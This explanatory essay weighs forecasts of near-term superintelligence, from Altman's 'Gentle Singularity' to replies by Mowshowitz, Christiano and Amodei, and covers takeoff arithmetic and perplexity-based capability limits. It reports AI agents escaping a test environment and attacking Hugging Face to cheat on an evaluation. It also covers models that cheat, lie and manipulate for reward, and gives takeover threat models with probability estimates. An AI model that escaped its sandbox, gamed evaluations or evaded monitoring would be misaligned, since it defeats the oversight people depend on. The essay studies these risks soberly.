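# Is digital superintelligence close, and why does AI progress feel less strange than expected?

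## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and describes it as a superintelligence research company before anything else. In June 2025 he published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, on his own website. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He added that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence", and that so far this is "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

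That second sentence joins a forecast that superintelligence is near to a report that the approach has felt ordinary. Altman backs the report with things anyone can check: robots do not yet walk the streets, most people do not talk to AI all day, and people still die of disease. Neither claim settles whether the other is true. The world could look quite normal two years before superintelligence if the change comes late and all at once, and one would also expect it to look normal if superintelligence were fifty years away.

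People who disagree about the forecast can therefore agree about the report but explain it differently. Altman thinks superintelligence is close and will arrive gradually, so people will get used to each step before the next. Others think it is close but may arrive abruptly. They think the present feels ordinary because the abrupt change hasn't happened yet, and that this feeling is a poor guide to what follows. A third group thinks superintelligence is further off, either because today's methods lack something important or because any technology takes decades to spread through an economy. They think life feels ordinary because AI is, so far, a fairly ordinary technology.

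Altman did not define superintelligence in the essay or say when it would arrive. His claim is hard to test until someone defines its terms.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 was better than any human at that game but could do nothing else. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts, and pick up the habits of the office as a new employee would. Definitions of AGI differ widely in how capable the machine must be. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) used the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. A definition that required the machine to replace most office staff would be much harder to meet. Two forecasters can therefore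 give dates decades apart mainly because they define AGI differently.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up and given a thousand years, would ever reach a single human insight. A company that had an AGI could get something like the weak form by buying more and faster chips, but the strong form would require new design.

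There is no agreed scale for how much more intelligent a machine is than people. The lack of one became a practical problem in November 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to humans. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI proposed to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is good for ranking models, but it doesn't measure how a model compares with a good chemist at chemistry.

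Researchers track progress towards these goals with more modest measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. Suppose a model finds a way to train its successors with half the computing power. Its developers use the saved computing power to train a stronger model, which then finds another improvement. In the full form of the loop, no human takes part. Altman wrote that using AI tools to find insights for better AI is different from a system rewriting its own code unaided, but he called this use of tools a "larval version" of the loop.

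Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. If AGI arrived in January 2030, the takeoff would be fast if superintelligence followed that summer and slow if it took until 2045. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, which could mean within a week or a decade. Altman's remark that the takeoff has started, taken literally, implies that human-level AI already existed in June 2025. He probably meant something looser, since later in the essay he speaks only of "something close to AGI".

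The speed of takeoff depends on how the time each pass through the loop takes changes from one generation to the next. Suppose an AI system needs 24 months to produce its successor, and each later generation needs a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one needed. If *r* is one half, the generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24/(1 − *r*), or 48 months. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 240 months, or twenty years. If *r* is 1, a new generation appears every two years, and if each one multiplies ability by the same factor, ability grows exponentially at a constant percentage rate. If *r* is above 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows down.

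No real process would finish an endless series, because chips, electricity and experiments all take time. The sketch is still useful because it shows that the same mechanism can produce a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on the value of *r*. That value is hard to estimate early on. If *r* is 0.9, the second generation takes 21.6 months instead of the 24 it would take at a steady pace, and an ordinary delay could easily hide the difference.

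The singularity is the supposed period when AI drives technological change faster than people can foresee or follow. The word comes from mathematics, where it describes a point like *x* = 0 for the function 1/*x*, which grows past every limit as *x* approaches zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. The event horizon in Altman's first sentence is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that enters can get back out. Vinge gave his fellow science-fiction writers as an early example of people finding the future harder to foresee. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into an "opaque wall" in the near future.

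Because the definition depends on what people can follow, observers can look at the same events and disagree about whether the singularity has begun. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reports that Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group disagreed because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself, and because OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's test concerns control, while Altman's, to judge by his essay, concerns the pace of change, so they could agree on every fact about the incident and still give different answers.

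### What people expected instead

When Altman writes that things "should be" weirder, he is comparing them with old expectations about AI. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reports that in 1951 Alan Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they learned to think. The statistician I. J. Good argued for a similar idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control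 it.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He did better in predicting that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry, since today's leading systems run on artificial neural networks. His argument concerns the direction of progress, not its speed. Even if every premise is true, *r* could be 0.5, 0.99 or even 1.2, because each machine could design a better one but take longer to do it than the last.

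Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and perhaps to surprise the researchers who caused it. He could describe what might follow "a month or two (or a day or two)" later only by analogy, most closely to the rise of humankind. This is the strong form of the idea that prediction ends, at a point where "our models must be discarded".

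Vinge's account of the years before the singularity is much less dramatic, and people quote it less. He expected automation to move into higher-level jobs and critics of machine intelligence to have good press for a while. He also expected radical ideas, including the singularity itself, to become commonplace faster and faster. Someone who believed him in 1993 had no reason to expect the streets of 2025 to look strange.

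Kurzweil expected a more visible approach, with computers passing the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and the singularity coming in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. Together they would provide 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly his figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy that much, and each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human intelligence, the level he chose to call the singularity.

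AI Impacts asks why Kurzweil set the threshold for 2045 at a billion times the intelligence of all humanity. If only computing power matters, matching all of humanity in the early 2030s should be disruptive enough. If software matters too, Kurzweil needed to show that it would be ready in time, but his case rests on the rapid growth of brain science and gives no schedule to compare with the one for hardware. The year 2045 is best read as the date when a cost curve reaches a threshold he chose. His 2029 date is more useful for judging the present because it comes with a test, although many people would now think the Turing test too easy to count as AGI.

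Kurzweil and Altman nearly agree about the shape of the growth curve, but they disagree about what living through it is like. Kurzweil wrote in his book that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity and growth rates stay finite, and that the change will look like a sudden break only from the limited standpoint of present-day humans. Even so, Kurzweil is often taken to represent the abrupt singularity and Altman the gradual one, as in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account.

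Kurzweil's predictions do clash with the present on the technologies he expected alongside AI. In *Reinventing humanity*, a magazine article that restated the book, Kurzweil (2006) expected society to feel the full effects of a genetic revolution by 2020. He expected the effects of nanotechnology, which for him meant rebuilding bodies and goods molecule by molecule, to be obvious by the mid to late 2020s. At the end of 2026 they are not. The wonders Altman lists as missing, robots, cures and easy space travel, are also things people have to build or test in the physical world. A good part of the reason AI progress feels less strange than expected, then, is that software advanced roughly on the futurists' timetable while the physical technologies they predicted with it did not.

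### What each position has to show

Anyone who claims that superintelligence is close has to show that the measured gains are real and continuing, and that they carry over from tests to work people would otherwise pay a human to do. Rising test scores are weak evidence if the systems still cannot finish an ordinary project alone. Anyone who predicts a date for superintelligence also has to define it.

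The gradual version of the claim has an extra requirement. AI has to speed up research enough to reach superintelligence soon, but something else (the supply of chips, the time experiments take, the need for human approval) also has to keep each step small enough for people to absorb. In December 2026, Altman told an audience that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). A gentle singularity is compatible with such acceleration only up to a point, and people who expect one should be able to say roughly where that point is.

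People who think superintelligence is further off can accept that AI is useful and improving, but they have to name what will hold it back and show that it is already doing so. They might point to test scores that rise while unaided work lags far behind, or to gains that take more resources each time. Vinge described what he would expect to see if the singularity were never going to happen. Hardware would level off because nobody could automate the complexity of designing it, and the machines would be very powerful, but the intellectual runaway would never start. Most people who expect a long wait today don't need to claim that superintelligence will never arrive. But their position would be much harder to defend if AI systems in many fields began to carry research projects from the first question to a result that experts accept, with no human help.

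The abrupt version is the hardest to check in advance because its proponents expect the decisive change to come late, perhaps with little warning, so an ordinary present is not evidence for or against their view. They have to show that AI takes over a growing share of the work of building AI, that the time between comparable advances shrinks as it does so, and that neither a shortage of chips nor slow experiments set the pace once people have left the process. In the arithmetic above, they need *r* to be well below 1 and to stay there.

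## The case that superintelligence is close and will arrive gradually

*The Gentle Singularity* moves from what AI companies have already built to how people will feel as the companies build more. Altman's early, empirical premises about research, money and machines support his claim that superintelligence is close. His claim that it will arrive gently depends mainly on a prediction about how people adapt and on the shape of the curve of progress.

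### The premises

Altman writes that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us." He means the scientific insights that led to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and to o3, a later model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. He expects these insights to take the field very far. If he is right, most of the remaining work is building bigger computers and good engineering. His claim is hard to test because nobody can know how many insights are missing until they have been found.

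He then argues that AI speeds up AI research. Scientists have told him that they are two or three times as productive as before AI, and he considers what would follow if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times as fast. He offers no evidence for speed-ups that large beyond the self-improvement loop itself.

Money is supposed to drive a similar loop, in which AI creates economic value that pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. The loop can sustain itself if customers' payments cover the cost of the new data centres, but if investors cover it, the loop lasts only as long as they expect a large return.

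The robot premise is the most speculative. Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots by ordinary methods. The robots then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As this happens, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, one cent would buy the electricity for nearly 300 queries. If robots could do all this, the slow physical work of mining and building would hold AI back less.

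The argument assumes that people get used to things. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," Altman writes, meaning the least that anyone expects. He gave a newer example in an interview with the businessman John Collison for Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). A child of eight or ten can now have AI make a complete video game in ten minutes, and Altman thinks such children will never find this astonishing because they have always expected it of computers. He is probably right, but people can get used to a technology without being able to cope with it, as when an illustrator finds AI pictures normal but has lost her clients to them.

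Finally, Altman claims that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". If ability doubled every year, someone looking five years ahead would see a 32-fold rise, while the level five years ago would look tiny, at one thirty-second of today's. These ratios are the same at every point on the curve, so no year stands out as the one when everything changed. Altman asks readers to remember how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like.

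This last premise is hard to reconcile with the one about research. The view stays the same only if the growth rate does. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, the amount of change people saw between 2020 and 2025 would take six months. If they could do it in a month, that change would take about two weeks. In the earlier arithmetic, Altman's smooth exponential has *r* equal to 1, but his hopes for AI research require *r* below 1. People managed the last five years well enough, but that is little evidence that they could manage the same amount of change in two weeks. To keep both premises, Altman needs a brake on progress, as any gradual account does, and in 2025 he did not name one.

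### The dated predictions

Altman gave years for three of his expectations, with less confidence each time. He wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Nearly half of 2025 had passed when Altman made his statement about agents, so it was more a report than a prediction. For programming it has held up, at least at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as saying in February 2026 that writing C++ code by hand is "over". OpenAI had recently said that its coding model Codex 5.3 helped develop itself. When Altman recalled a Codex outage in the October interview, Collison joked that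 everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman answered, "not all the way". All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the tool. Outside programming, "real cognitive work" is too vague to assess, because it could mean anything from filling in a spreadsheet to running a department.

The prediction for 2026 came true, at least in mathematics. In February, Altman told journalists that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, an event that used research-level problems with no published proof. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, sooner than Altman expected. Mathematics is a favourable case because experts can check a proof line by line without a laboratory.

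The deadline for the robot prediction is the end of 2027. The prediction is also very weak as worded. Factory arms that weld car bodies already do a task in the real world, and the word "may" means the prediction would not be wrong even if nothing happened. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman predicted such robots would be commonplace by 2027, but he did not. A prediction worth scoring would be that one robot can do many unfamiliar jobs in a building it has never been in.

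Altman was right about the one real prediction whose date has passed and, if anything, was too cautious. But all three predictions are about what machines can do, so while they are evidence that he judges the pace of AI well, they don't test whether its arrival will be gentle.

### What he has said since

Altman's dates for superintelligence have moved closer. In 2023 he, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever defined it as "AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), which ran under a headline about the world having ten years to prepare. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that early versions of true superintelligence might be only "a couple of years" away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. That would be about 2028 instead of 2033. At the same summit, Demis Hassabis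 of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had questioned whether current designs can reach even AGI.

He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This is a claim about a total, like Kurzweil's sums of computing power. It could be true if data centres ran billions of copies of a system no better than a good human expert, so it should not count as a predicted date for superintelligence.

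In another February interview, Altman said to expect "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and called this stressful and anxiety-inducing, The Decoder reports. Eight months earlier, he had thought that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

In July, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes do not mention self-improvement. Altman again described progress as a smooth curve, saying that AI had followed an exponential with no single tipping point. He also said that the curve could now "go one way or another", which fits less well with the idea that progress will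 simply continue as before.

By September he no longer described the present as uneventful. When Fortune's interviewer mentioned a wild week of news, he replied, "They're all wild now." He called the escape of OpenAI's agents in July the company's biggest wake-up call, and said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it. He also accepted a definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically useful work, but said it was pedantic to argue over whether it had arrived, which makes his forecasts harder to score.

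In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This undercuts the essay's argument that five manageable years are a reason to expect more of them. He and Brockman also rejected handing control to AI gradually. People can accept every step of a slow change and still end up with a result they would have refused at the start.

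Altman still believes that progress is continuous and that its results will be very good. "Society and the model will evolve together," he said in August, in an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But he no longer expects the transition to stay gentle mostly on its own. This is a change of degree, since the essay already asked developers to solve the safety problems first. It ended with the wish that humanity might pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". After the summer of 2026, he can no longer hope for an uneventful passage, and he now thinks a smooth one will require rules.

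### Limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman proposed such rules on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the limits because people may be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that its aims match what people want. In a post on X that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

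To set the thresholds, they favour perplexity alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run it on text that was not in its training data and record the probability it gave to each token that followed. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its score would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2.8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

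Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code. The middle column below converts Pachocki's scores, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
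| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Perplexity thus fell only from 2.7 choices to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and models that can produce new mathematics. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know which abilities will appear in the next range. A limit based on perplexity would therefore be measurable, but developers could not predict which abilities it would restrict.

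No one knows how low the score can go, either. Some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so the floor is above zero. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, or about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

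OpenAI's perplexity scores have not improved smoothly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them, and that the scores then improved sharply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI took the measurements, but thezvi doubts it. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from later phases, especially from teaching models to reason at length, so overall ability may have risen more smoothly than the scores suggest.

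A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of those gains. OpenAI would have stayed under it for almost three years while its models became far more capable. The limit will have to depend heavily on the other tests, which Altman and Brockman do not name.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This modestly supports the premise that AI speeds up AI research. It also gives some reason to doubt the premise that researchers already have the hard insights, unless that long-term research was finished before Altman wrote his essay.

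The progress Pachocki expects next sounds sudden. He describes a model solving problems that he and his colleagues had long thought about, one after another in a single chat thread, and calls the experience "deeply surreal". He thinks a similar rush of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research could keep up with it. If he is right, progress will be gradual only if developers choose to slow it down, a condition missing from Altman's essay.

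Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total uncertainty of 800 units, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. Dividing by the size of the file instead of by the number of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test text. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split in the same way, where it scored 0.819. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

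Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They do say that going past the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of what developers should have to achieve before they go further, but none is yet in standard use.

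Anthropic, a rival company, announced a different way to slow AI progress on the same day. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This wait hardly matters while each generation takes months, but if generations became very short, it would limit them to at most 26 a year.

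### Altman's commercial interest

Altman's 2025 claims that superintelligence is close and that the transition will be gentle were both good for his business. OpenAI needs investors to pay for its computers, and an investor who expects superintelligence in 2028 will pay more for a share of the company than one who expects it in 2050. A public that expects a gentle transition also has less reason to demand strict regulation.

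This is a reason to discount whatever depends on his word alone, such as his dates, the productivity scientists reported to him, and his hints in February about models better than the public ones. The proposal for limits deserves some suspicion too. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI published its scores partly to stay in the news and become the industry's reference. Altman and Brockman write that pausing their most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost", which shared rules would impose on their rivals too. Landymore compares the plea for limits to satire, since Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down.

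But the evidence that Altman doesn't believe his own forecasts is weak. He wrote about why people should fear and regulate superintelligence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had "nothing at stake", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He owns no equity in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. He has since called this a mistake because it confused people, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He still gains power and standing if OpenAI succeeds, and his forecasts could be wrong by decades even if he is sincere.

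His stake in the outcome does not affect claims that other people can check. A proof is valid or not regardless of who paid for the computer that found it, and Microsoft, a competitor, produced the result on OpenAI's test. The conflict between accelerating research and a smooth curve would also be just as serious if he had no stake.

Unlike an outside forecaster, Altman can help make his forecast come true, by building larger computers or pausing a training run. When he says superintelligence will arrive gradually, he is partly stating what he intends to do. But he also wants several competing laboratories, because he fears what a single person, company or country might do with too much power. The more laboratories there are, the more of them have to accept the same limits for his intention to matter.

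## The case that it is close and may arrive abruptly

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Altman that superintelligence is close but rejects the idea that it will arrive gently. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his reply to Altman's essay, he calls the present quiet the "calm before the storm", or perhaps just "how exponentials work". He argues that something new makes the world look weird only once it is built, however close it was beforehand. In June 1945, nobody in Hiroshima could have told from daily life that physicists in New Mexico were a month away from testing an atomic bomb.

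Some people answer such warnings by saying that the singularity has not hit anyone hard yet. Mowshowitz thinks this is irrelevant because nobody has built superintelligence. The comparison with the bomb is imperfect because AI companies sell weaker systems along the way, which could cause some disruption early. Mowshowitz thinks these systems have caused less disruption than they could, mostly because people haven't discovered what the systems can do.

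Mowshowitz also disputes Altman's reassurances. Altman wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did these things in 1000 BCE, so Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive. Altman also claims that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to being decapitated, or to competing with something far more capable than they are. In chess, a human working with a computer could briefly beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. After the Industrial Revolution, people found new work that machines couldn't do, but a superintelligence could do the new work too.

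These are good reasons to doubt that people will adapt as they have before, but most of them concern the eventual outcome and give little evidence of how fast it will come. An AI that does every job better would leave people without an economic role whether it took a month to arrive or twenty years. Anyone who expects an abrupt arrival also needs to explain what would make progress speed up so much and why most people would not see it coming.

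### Progress inside the companies

The best-known explanation is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month as it uses AI to automate its own research. The company first builds an automated coder, an AI that can do all of its programming, while human researchers still decide which experiments to run.

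Faster coding alone speeds up research only so much, because experiments also need scarce chips. Researchers therefore need "research taste", the judgement to pick the experiments most likely to teach them something. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and five of the experiments its best people choose lead to improvements. An AI with better taste might get ten improvements from the same chips.

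At that stage the company has a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. Such a system might know little about law or medicine, but the company can use it to work on AI that beats the top human experts at virtually everything, and then on superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the coder arrives in March 2027, the AI researcher in September and superintelligence by the end of the year.

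In the scenario, the public sees little of this until late because the company keeps its strongest systems for itself. These systems are worth more as researchers than as products, and selling them would also help competitors. Customers get a cheaper, weaker model in July, and in October they learn from a leaked memo that the company's best system may be pursuing its own aims.

Even an ordinary delay between using a model internally and selling it can hide a lot of progress from the public. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer. If AI made research ten times as fast, a four-month delay like that would hide more than three years of progress at the usual pace.

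*AI 2027* is a story, and its plausibility depends on whether better AI researchers could get much more out of a limited supply of chips. But people inside the companies could see early whether events were following it. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the scenario, concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They based this on an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The size of the speed-up surprised them, since less than three months earlier they had put its chance below 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

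Mowshowitz thinks the chance of that is somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates, so someone can accept the whole mechanism of *AI 2027* and still be unsure of the year. He advises people to have a plan that works whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

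### Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself.

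In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He said the risk of AI taking over within the year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

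In three lectures that month, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

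These numbers are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year at full speed, and half of such arrivals end in a takeover, the risk for the year is about 17%, significantly more than 10%. But Christiano told his audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any number, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

He argues that progress will be fast because AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics. He expects this to bring much faster gains within a year or two, and perhaps soon billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but imperfect, because an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. He also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for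 people to compete with. If so, the slowness of the physical world would protect people less than many expect.

He argues that AI is dangerous because of how developers train models. Training rewards high scores, and he says models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went through almost the same stages as a takeover attempt. They took control of the computers running their own evaluation, but they did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

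The attack is better evidence about what capable agents might do than about when superintelligence will arrive. People also disagree about how typical such behaviour is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil was how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

Christiano wants companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Without that protection, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He doesn't think any single current alignment method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution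 as they improve, but people would then have to judge advice from systems they don't yet know they can trust.

Christiano's forecast surprised people partly because he had long been known for expecting a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he gave slow takeoff a widely used definition based on economic growth. In an earlier interview with Patel, also called *Paul Christiano*, he gave probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The two interviews used different milestones, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a one-in-three chance within a year is a much shorter forecast.

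Apart from the timing, Christiano's picture of how things could go wrong is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016, Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A takeoff can be gradual, with each system only a little better than the last, and still be over in a year if the systems follow each other quickly enough. The surprise is that so little of the economy has changed when Christiano thinks the end could be a year away.

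### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can see internal progress that outsiders have to guess at. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

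Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to improve their monitoring and testing, work on alignment, and develop ways to see what happens inside a model, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

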